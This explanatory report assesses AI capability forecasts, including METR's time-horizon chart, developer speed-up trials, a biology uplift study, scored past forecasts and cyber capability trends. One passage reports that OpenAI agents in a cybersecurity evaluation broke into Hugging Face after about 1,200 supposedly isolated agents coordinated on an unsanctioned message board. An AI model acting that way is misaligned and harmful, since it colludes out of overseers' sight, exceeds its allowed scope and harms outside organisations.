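
METR's November 2026 update included tasks that a program can't easily mark. Models had to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America, relaying an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR employees considered none of these evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

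These results support the suspicion that coding scores exaggerate what models can do when success is hard to define. Developers can automatically reward a model for a correct proof or a working program, but rewarding it for choosing a good research question is much harder. Still, forecasters can't tell from a verdict of "not useful" how close the models came, which is a common problem at the bottom of an S-curve. They would learn more from a graded scale, or from asking how much work a researcher would need to do to make each evaluation usable.

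METR has tried such a graded measure. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human expert achieve the same improvement. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that a further 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work, at a cost of about $2,500.

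Six models each had up to $10,000 to try to improve on an existing record. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no gains that survived checking, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. A computer can time a training run exactly, so difficulty in scoring the work can't explain these modest results. The contest was hard because people had already found the easy improvements, which is also true of much real research.

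### Developers with and without AI

METR's 2025 trial tested AI tools on work that developers were doing anyway and found that the tools slowed them down by 19%. Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the trial is good evidence against a large speedup but leaves the size of the slowdown uncertain.

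The result and METR's own chart, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, can both be right, because the chart uses the times of people who are new to a project. When METR asked outside contractors to do jobs on its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A job that takes a maintainer one hour could therefore count as 5 to 18 hours on the chart, well beyond the model's horizon.

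METR's later study, published in February 2026, estimated that developers from the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and that newly recruited developers finished them 4% faster. Both confidence intervals included zero.

Developers also held back some tasks from the trial because they expected AI to speed them up, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and doesn't affect the rest. If the tasks are equally long, AI saves 25% of the time. But a developer who doesn't want to risk doing the first kind without AI may submit only the second kind, and the trial would then find no saving. Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once, so the time spent on a single task no longer measured how much they got done. METR's estimate may therefore be well below the true speedup, and such trials will become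 harder to run as people grow more reluctant to work without AI.

Asking people how much faster they are avoids this problem but isn't reliable either. The developers in the first trial thought AI had sped them up. METR treated Anthropic employees' estimate of a twelvefold speedup as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports two of METR's reasons: the employees had put little effort into their answers, and faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor. METR also warned that the 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark index might overstate the real improvement, because the index relies on tasks that are easy to check.

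### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

Companies can also record how often agents succeed at the work employees give them. At OpenAI, success rates rose steeply between March and October 2026 but differed greatly between kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

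TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives success rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure, although software is usually easier to test than a message to a colleague. How easily a computer can check the result therefore doesn't seem to explain these differences. The categories may also contain tasks of different lengths. Whatever the cause, a single success rate for "AI research" leaves out most of what someone planning to automate it would need to know.

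The improvement since March may not come entirely from better models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Avoiding tasks that agents do badly would raise the success rate even if the models had not improved, while giving agents harder tasks would cause the figures to understate the improvement.

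The futurist Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses the company data to argue that the best-known charts are badly wrong about real work. He finds that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The 80% horizons he extrapolates from the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also says the gap is growing, since OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

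The long horizons in this comparison are estimates. Thirty-three times 16 minutes is nearly nine hours, more than twice the longest 80% horizon that Naam reads from METR's chart. The earlier rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra, just under four hours, is about 14 times OpenAI's figure.

A difference in who sets the task lengths could fully explain a gap of that size. METR's contractors were 5 to 18 times slower than maintainers, and OpenAI's estimates are for work on projects its researchers know well. Naam accepts that expertise can explain a tenfold difference, but thinks the gap is too large for expertise to explain all of it.

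Success also means different things in the two sets of data. METR's tasks are solvable and a program marks the answers, but a researcher may give an agent a vague or impossible request, or one that fails because a tool breaks. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this, so the 16 minutes is partly his estimate. Without the adjustment, the gap would be wider. He reports that the adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

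His claim about growth matters more for forecasting, and the published success rates allow a rough check. The table is based on a curve of the type METR uses, drawn through the success rates for OpenAI's two groups of tasks. The groups are placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
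| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% success, growth inside OpenAI looks only a little slower than METR's recent trend, which doubles about every four months. At 80%, it looks far slower, as Naam says. The two results differ because the agents improved more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. The 80% figures are much less certain because they lie far outside the range of the two groups, and a change in the tasks that researchers delegated could affect all the results. Google published figures for only one period, so we can't tell from them whether the gap there is growing.

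If growth were equally fast in both settings, even a 33-fold gap would only be a delay. Five doublings multiply a horizon by 32, so with a doubling time of four months, real work would reach a given level about 20 months after the extrapolated benchmark. That delay would matter much more to a company launching a product next spring than to a legislature planning for the next decade. If Naam is right about growth at 80% success, the delay will keep growing, and unattended AI research may be much further off than METR's chart suggests.

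OpenAI's figures can also understate how useful the agents are, because a task that an agent almost finishes doesn't count as an autonomous success. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. When asked separately about their computing power, they gave a median answer of 30%. Both questions were hypothetical, but people wouldn't usually put such a high value on a tool that saved them no work.

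### From test scores to danger

Someone who wants to cause harm may not need a model that meets the 50% bar. A company that sent customers the wrong bill half the time would soon go out of business, but a criminal who used a model to attack a thousand companies could profit from a 2% success rate, which would give about 20 break-ins. Repeated attempts on the same target would help less, because a model that fails a task once tends to fail it again. Marcus's objection about reliability is therefore weaker for crimes that an attacker can attempt cheaply against many targets.

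Other differences between tests and reality make real attacks harder than scores suggest. In METR's *June 2026 progress report*, agents were significantly weaker when a challenge required strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of what an opponent would do. Real defenders notice intrusions and respond to them, while most of METR's time-horizon tasks use environments that don't react.

Making a biological weapon requires laboratory work as well as scientific knowledge. Models have outscored experts on written science questions such as those in GPQA, but answering a question about an experiment is different from carrying it out. Hong and colleagues tested this difference in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models or ordinary internet resources while attempting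 a series of tasks that stood in for the laboratory work of making a virus.

In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. AI clearly didn't make most of the novices competent at virology.

The trial was much less able to rule out a smaller effect. With only nine completions, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 in favour of the AI group. AI could have nearly doubled the completion rate without the trial detecting it. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, which is some sign of a benefit. For example, 69% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, though this difference could be due to chance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on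 a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The models also date from mid-2025. Since GPT-5's release that August, the longest reported time horizon on software tasks has grown roughly tenfold. Nobody can calculate how much that growth would raise success rates in laboratory work, where a model has to guide a person through physical tasks. The trial is good evidence that written tests overstated how much those models helped novices, but weak evidence about newer models. It also doesn't show how much AI helps trained biologists, who need less help with basic technique and may be better at spotting wrong advice.

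Repeating the trial with new models would be valuable, but recruiting people and having them do the experiments takes months. By the time the results appear, companies may have released several stronger models. Governments will probably have to combine slow, realistic trials with quick, less realistic tests, and accept that the two will cover different generations of models.

### Abilities that nobody tested

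Most of the evidence so far suggests that benchmark scores exaggerate what models can do. A fixed test can also miss abilities, because it measures only what its designers thought to include. For example, a forecaster who had tracked everything in the 2016 table from Erdil's essay for Epoch AI would have had no warning that models would learn to program.

A time horizon measured with one agent at a time, however accurate, also cannot reveal how well agents cooperate. None of the tasks in METR's original suite involved other agents, which METR listed as a reason the suite might be easier than real life. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's investigation the following month found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned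 message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Benchmarks can also understate what models do for heavy spenders. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, while those at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Some of this spending goes to running many agents in parallel, and much of it may be wasted. But a benchmark that gives one agent a modest budget can't measure what a user could achieve with ten times as much.

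New tests sometimes reveal large abilities that older ones could not measure. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, agents have to recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. METR reported in June that agents could complete some tasks of this kind that would take people weeks. The same report described agents as weak at strategy and stealth, so a policymaker could have read it as a reason for either more or less concern, depending on the job in question.

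In its assessment for that report, METR went beyond benchmarks and used information from companies about how they use agents, public evidence of real-world performance, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Such challenges give testers a better chance of discovering something they hadn't thought to measure, but they are harder to turn into a trend. Testers learn from each attempt, so a challenge that surprised them once may not be a fair comparison the next time.

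## How past forecasts turned out

Several forecasts made since late 2024 have passed their target dates and can now be checked. The record is short and comes mostly from people who expected fast progress, but it shows which kinds of question they got right.

### How to score a forecast

A forecast can be scored fairly only if the forecaster specified in advance the test, the deadline and whose measurements would count. Even then, the thing being predicted can change. A survey of forecasts for 2025 included a question on whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but in April OpenAI dropped persuasion from its ratings. Another question was about OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, and in July its maintainers changed most of those tasks.

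The best scale for measuring a forecast's error depends on what was forecast. Percentage points work for a test score in the middle of its range, but log-odds work better near the ends. Ratios work better for quantities that grow exponentially. Predicting 10 hours when the answer is 20 is a miss of one doubling, and so is predicting 100 when the answer is 200. For yes-or-no questions, a common measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

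Forecasts that give ranges can also be scored on how often those ranges contain the outcome. 80% ranges should contain it about 80% of the time, and if they always do, they are too wide.

Finally, an error means little until we compare it with the error of a simple rule:

skill = 1 − (forecast's error / simple rule's error)

A skill of zero means the forecaster was no more accurate than the simple rule used for comparison. In AI, it is easy to beat a rule that predicts no change, but harder to beat one that extends the current trend.

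Waiting for outcomes takes time, so researchers also run backtests. They give a method only the data up to some past date and check its predictions against what happened next. If they choose a method because it did well in a backtest, that backtest understates its error. Suppose six methods each have a true error of 10 points, and luck typically moves each measured error by 2 points. The best of the six will show an error of about 7.5 points on average, but its error on new data will be about 10. Researchers also know roughly what happened after the cutoff date when they decide which methods to try, even if they withhold the later data from the computer.

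### Six methods and their backtest

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, backtested six ways of predicting the benchmark scores of the best models. Each method starts from either a model's release date or the compute used to train it. Two of the methods take one step, fitting an S-curve directly from the date or the compute to the score. The other four take two steps:

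ability = c × (date or compute) + d

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(e × ability + f)))

Two of these four measure ability by Elo, a rating based on people's choices between pairs of anonymous answers on the website Chatbot Arena. The other two use PC-1, the single number that best summarises a model's results across many benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the straight line to frontier models only, but fitted the S-curve to all the models because they expected ability and score to be related in the same way for weak and strong models.

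The backtest split 38 models by release date into four equal groups. It fitted each method to the oldest group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error for frontier models across six benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Route to the score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 11.9 | 12.5 |
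| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The date does better than compute in the two-step methods, even though dates don't improve models. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that this is because the date captures both growing compute and better methods. The ranking is uncertain, though, because there were few frontier models to test on. Some of the test periods were also only two months long, so the backtest is weak evidence of how accurate forecasts for a year ahead would be.

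The real forecasts, for January 2026, used date and Elo, the second-best method, because almost every frontier model has an Elo rating. One set was for models with a simple harness, and the other was for models with the best publicly known setup. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with the simple harness and 62% with the best public setup. That gap is larger than any error in the table.

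### What forecasters expected of 2025

At about the same time, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to forecast what AI would be able to do by the end of 2025. The 421 respondents were not typical of the public or of experts. Most came through X or the site's newsletter, and half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI analysed the answers together with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

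The table compares the respondents' median forecasts with those of Pimpale and colleagues, who assumed the best public setup for SWE-bench and Cybench and a simple setup for RE-Bench. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, on which a score of 1 matches a human expert's solution. Cybench consists of tasks from professional hacking competitions.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Result |
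|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (72% with o3) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% with o3) | | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the survey median missed by 10 points on average. A forecast of no change after OpenAI announced its o3 model would have missed by 30, so the survey's skill was about 0.67. Almost all of that improvement came from three benchmarks. On the fourth, SWE-bench Verified, the survey missed by 7 points, while a forecast of no change from o3's score would have missed by 9.

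On SWE-bench and Cybench, the formula and the crowd were about equally accurate. Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts were 6 points too high on SWE-bench and 16 too low on Cybench, a typical error of 12 points, somewhat worse than the 9.5 in the backtest. They had warned that their forecasts might be too low because the method did not account for reasoning models. On RE-Bench, the crowd's median was almost exactly right, while Pimpale and colleagues' forecast, which assumed a simple harness, was far too low. They expected models to reach a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13 a year before that central date, although on only five of the seven tasks. Its result fell within the interval, but the interval was nearly eight years wide, so this is weak evidence of accuracy, and a range that wide is hard to use for planning.

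The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. Forecasts made before o3 was announced were far too low, those made afterwards were somewhat too high, and the errors cancelled out in the median. Faulty problems in SWE-bench may partly explain why the forecast for that benchmark was too high. Epoch AI assumed that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty, but OpenAI's audit found faulty tests in about 16%.

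Respondents' 80% ranges contained the benchmark results 81% of the time, close to the 80% that perfect calibration would give. However, the 684 ranges all concerned the same five results, so they are closer to five tests of calibration than to 684.

Forecasts of AI's effects outside benchmarks were worse. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) of $16 billion. It reached $30.4 billion, and only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges contained that figure. The survey had given a starting figure of $4.7 billion, while Epoch AI's later estimate for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. If respondents simply multiplied the figure they were given, the outdated baseline explains about half of the miss, measured in ratios. The rest came from revenue growing faster than they expected, nearly fivefold in a year.

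By contrast, respondents overestimated public concern about technology. The median respondent predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

OpenAI raised its risk ratings in all three categories it kept. The median respondent had put the chance of this at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge forecasting skill, and the ratings are OpenAI's judgments, not measurements of harm. Many respondents had argued that models wouldn't give non-experts meaningful help with these weapons, but OpenAI's ratings contradicted this. Epoch AI mentions another study in which biology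 experts and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) also badly underestimated this kind of help.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected such machines later. The later group was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The two groups may disagree less about next year's scores than about what the scores mean, in which case another year of benchmark results won't resolve their disagreement.

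### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey. She overestimated almost every benchmark except FrontierMath and underestimated revenue by nearly half. In January 2026 she published new forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and these have mostly turned out too low.

Her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index is a good test of the rule of assuming that a trend will continue. The best model scored 154 and the index had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so the trend implied 169.5 for the end of 2026. She predicted 169. GPT-6 Astra reached 169 in September, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November. Epoch had revised the index in between, but the revision changed most models' scores by only about a point.

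Her median forecast for METR's longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March she had called that much too conservative and, on Planned Obsolescence, raised her guess to more than 100 hours. Of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time.

It isn't clear yet that the March guess was better than the January one. If the working week that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra means 40 hours, the January median was too low by less than one doubling, and the March guess of 100 hours was too high by more than one. But Astra came out in September, and if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best model at the end of December would be at about 85 hours, much closer to the March guess. METR also measured Astra on a new set of tasks. Cotra had only one new and very noisy measurement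 in March, and it is hard to know how much a single result like that should change a forecast.

She also made forecasts about ten specific feats, giving five an 80% chance of happening by the end of the year and five a 20% chance. She scored them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Two of the five she had rated at 80% had clearly happened: a model had finished a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old, and several systems had earned full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A third, writing a simple but playable visual novel, probably had too. The other two, making a coherent four-minute video and organising a child's birthday party, were close or unclear.

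She counted one of the less likely five, a publishable mathematics paper, as met "in spirit". Models had answered more than a dozen open questions, but some people doubted that the models could write up the results properly. No model had organised a wedding for 100 guests.

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But if her probabilities were right, about four of the five more likely milestones and one of the others should happen by December, and the August tally is consistent with that. She also notes that she picked tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI. Scoring also took judgment, and the two AI models she used to help gave different answers about the birthday party.

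### Grading AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027* included dated predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores the pace of progress on each one, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted. Overall, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The scenario, published in April 2025, predicted that AI would go from automating all coding to superintelligence between January and December 2027, 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, the same events would happen 32 to 49 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. The graders moved the dates back further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected growth in compute and research staff to slow.

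The 65% figure depends a good deal on the grading method. The graders averaged within each subject first, because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The time horizon's grade also depends on which curve counts as the prediction. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as the published curve, which contained an error, and 1.04 times as fast as a central curve from the group's own model.

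The forecast for AI's effect on the speed of research got its low grade mostly because the group corrected its starting point. After METR's 2025 trial, in which AI tools slowed developers down, the group decided that it had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. A forecast that starts too high will look too optimistic at every later date, even if it gets the growth right. A member of the group told a reader on the AI Futures Project blog that this arguably made the grade unfairly harsh.

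SWE-bench Verified seems to be a plainer miss on the graders' figures, but an outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, calls the prediction remarkably close. The scenario predicted a score of 85% for mid-2025, up from 72%. The graders put the best actual score at 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, which is less than a fifth of the predicted rise. *Checking in on AI-2027* gives that model 80%, and gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 82% at the end of September. The two reviews probably count different ways of running the models. Revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, with OpenAI at about $20 billion against a prediction of $18 billion. In a later reply to readers of Second Thoughts, one of the graders said revenue had since moved further ahead.

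By July 2026 the group's overall estimate had risen to about 75%. METR then reported on its weeks inside Anthropic, and on 10 November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that reality was five months ahead of the scenario. That claim covers only how much AI speeds up AI progress, which they put at 1.7 times, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier 65%.

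Their own model missed this badly. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November. They looked for the flaw but reached no firm conclusion. METR's estimate may also be off. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true increase in pace could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and warned that progress in the comparison period might have been unusually slow. If the true increase were close to 1.3 times, the August model would look much less wrong. Naam thinks the scenario is still far too fast, because success rates on real work inside OpenAI have risen much more slowly than it implies.

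The group's forecast dates have moved a lot in a short time. They moved later during 2025, but in April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because newly measured models had stayed on the faster trend. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that little had changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, all of them expected AI that can replace human AI researchers, a harder milestone, to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Revising a forecast on new evidence is reasonable, but a government that had planned around the August dates would have had to redo its plans in November.

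### The UK's cyber trend

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures time horizons for hacking tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that these were doubling every eight months, which ministers publicised in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026 its internal estimate was 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above both trend lines.

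A time horizon that doubles every 4.7 months will be about four times as long after two years as one that doubles every eight months, and nearly 40 times as long after five years.

AISI had checked how much its 4.7-month estimate depended on any one model by leaving out each model in turn. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check was useful, but it could only show that the existing results agreed with one another, and the next two models departed from the trend.

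It is hard to say how far the two models exceeded the earlier trend. AISI had only six tasks that take people eight hours or more, the longest taking 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limits how much text a model can process on each task to keep scores measurable. AISI says it can't tell yet whether the two models are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and that its curve is "not a future prediction", but readers who see a doubling time will still extend it into the future.

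A separate study by Lyptus Research, conducted with ten security professionals, found a similar speed-up. AI offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 but every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. This finding makes it less likely that AISI's choice of tasks caused the speed-up, though both studies tested models from the same few companies over the same period.

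### How few tests there have been

Forecasters have been most accurate on benchmark scores about a year ahead, with typical errors of around 10 points. They did worse on revenue, public opinion and risk ratings, which offered less past data to extrapolate from and depended more on other people's decisions. They have also misjudged how far results carry over from one kind of task to another. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes one such error. The writer had expected time horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's task suite, but later estimated that they were about 20 times as long.

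Forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look, and there are hardly any long-range forecasts of this kind to score. One is Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which estimated when companies could afford as much computation as a human brain might need to learn what it knows. Scott Alexander's retrospective, quoted in a reader comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, finds that the report was close on spending and on the price of computing. But one bad estimate was enough to spoil the forecast. The report assumed that better methods would make training 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow 3.7-fold at the assumed rate and 243-fold at the real one.

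Forecasts for 2025 were too low for Cybench scores and revenue, and too high for SWE-bench scores and public concern. In 2026 nearly every forecast that missed has been too low, including Cotra's index and horizon forecasts, AISI's trend, and the AI Futures Project's August model. According to Zvi, METR's own team had not expected much acceleration either, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

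It is tempting to conclude that forecasts of AI run too low and that policymakers should correct for this. But these misses are not separate pieces of evidence. They all cover the same months and largely the same few models, so one burst of progress could have caused every one of them. If n forecasts have errors with an average correlation of r, they tell us about as much about forecasters' general bias as this many independent ones:

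n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 provide about as much information as 1.2 independent forecasts. At the start of 2026, the grading of *AI 2027* suggested that forecasts run too high, and anyone who adjusted for this would have corrected in the wrong direction. Many of the same forecasters have since moved their dates earlier, so if progress slows in 2027, their next forecasts will probably all be too high.

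## Showing forecasts to non-specialist readers

Most policymakers see AI forecasts as a chart, usually METR's, which plots each model's time horizon against its release date. Few will ever read a backtest. The public response to the chart shows what can happen to a technical forecast when readers have only a minute to look at it.

### How METR's chart spread

METR published the chart in March 2025, and it spread largely as a screenshot. Witkin describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople sharing it on X. He also cites Zhengdong Wang, a Google DeepMind engineer, who said METR's benchmark introduced many people to the idea that AI will matter a great deal.

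The qualifications in METR's paper spread less widely than its findings. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus grants that the paper never claimed its findings applied to tasks in general, but complains that posts on social media made that claim anyway. He saw none that considered whether a graph about software might fail to hold for other kinds of thinking. Second Thoughts points out that the study gave some evidence against the most aggressive forecasts, rather than confirming that human-level AI was five years away.

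By April 2026 the general press had covered the chart. The New York Times article that The Indian Express reprinted also ran in Malaysia's The Star as *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). It describes AI companies competing to beat one another's time horizons, and suggests it may be only a slight exaggeration to say the chart is holding up the global stock market. This is hard to believe as stated, since investors could also see AI companies' revenue growing nearly fivefold in a year.

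MIT Technology Review covered the chart in February 2026, calling it "the most misunderstood graph in AI", and again on 20 November, when METR updated it. The second article said that people often misread the original chart because its measures are complex. Some readers got this warning indirectly, through a Newsroom America account compiled from two summaries of the article.

Newsroom America's account also shows how much the order of results affects what readers learn. The headline says AI lags on judgment, and the summary beneath it adds that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The article reports near the end that METR graded newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the same kind of work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Someone who stopped reading after the summary would learn that models are bad at designing evaluations,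 but not that they had improved a lot in a year. The two verdicts are also hard to reconcile without knowing where METR set the bar.

### Moore's law and the Keeling curve

The New York Times compares METR's chart to Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a cofounder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year and predicted that this would continue. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt instead compares the chart to the Keeling curve, the record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which showed how fast the gas was building up and gave governments something to plan around. He suggests that METR's chart could play the same role for AI risk, according to Nguyen and Fithian, who report both comparisons.

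Both comparisons make the chart look more solid than it is. Engineers can count the components on a chip, and chemists can measure the carbon dioxide in a flask of air, but a time horizon, as Nguyen and Fithian stress, is a statistical estimate that other people can criticise and improve. METR's first change of task suite lengthened GPT-5's horizon by 55%, whereas one part per million of carbon dioxide means the same now as it did in 1960. Climate scientists also had a physical theory connecting carbon dioxide to warming before Keeling took his first measurement, but nobody has a comparable theory of how much unemployment or danger follows from a longer time horizon.

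Moore's law is a better comparison in one respect, because the chip industry came to treat Moore's prediction as a target, which helped bring about the growth it described. If AI companies compete for longer time horizons and buy chips in the hope of keeping the trend going, as the New York Times describes, METR's trend may also be partly self-fulfilling. It would then be more likely to continue while the funding lasts, but less useful for predicting progress on work that nobody is competing over.

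### Why people use a chart anyway

METR's chart lets someone who has never heard of log-odds see in a few seconds that models went from doing seconds-long tasks to hours-long tasks within a few years. Most people don't grasp that pace as quickly from a paragraph of doubling times.

A common chart also gives people something specific to disagree about, and makes it easier to notice that its critics object to different things. The AI Futures Project extends the line, Ge and colleagues replace it with an S-curve, Witkin disputes the human timings it is based on, and Naam compares it with companies' records of real work. Naam's title calls the most important charts in AI "wrong", but he mostly argues against people who extend METR's measurements and then read them as a forecast of real research.

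New data can publicly show that a published trend line is wrong. Cotra could tell within about seven weeks that her median forecast of 24 hours was likely to be wrong, because METR had published a new data point to compare it with.

### What goes missing in the retelling

METR's own page gives context that screenshots of its chart leave out. Visitors can switch between the 50% and 80% horizons and between the old and new task suites, and a second plot shows every task coloured by how often a model succeeds at it. METR also warns readers there not to treat the chart as a complete record of the best models. The page had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, so a gap between dots can look like a lull in progress when METR hadn't measured the models. Thomas Kwa, one of METR's lead authors, has said that other people strip out the caveats.

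Descriptions of the chart for general readers often drop the success rate first. The New York Times article is otherwise careful about the chart's limits, but it describes the measure as the length of task that an AI agent could complete "reliably". The measure uses a 50% success rate, which few people would call reliable.

Globaia, which presents data on AI to the public, captions its version of the chart with the 50% success rate, the 95% confidence intervals, the doubling time of 129 days and the date of the data. On the same website, the overview in *Faster Than Oversight* reduces this to a headline figure of about 17 hours, called the "autonomous work horizon", with no success rate. A reader of the overview could reasonably but wrongly conclude both that a model can be left alone for 17 hours and that it will then hand over finished work.

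Ethan Mollick keeps the 50% success rate in One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*. He writes that in April 2026 the best AI could do 17 hours of human work, "and then the benchmark ran out". He adds that other studies, which he doesn't name, suggest the figure might now be 17 weeks or more. Seventeen working weeks is 680 hours, while METR's November update, as Faisal reports it, put recent models at about one working week. Readers can easily miss a gap that large when the number comes at the end of a smooth curve.

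Mollick gave Claude Opus 5.5 a couple of sentences of instructions to do the research and draw the charts, then chose from many versions. The model also caught an error in his arithmetic. Charts like these now take almost no effort to make, which is good for explaining things, but the most striking of twenty versions may also be the most exaggerated.

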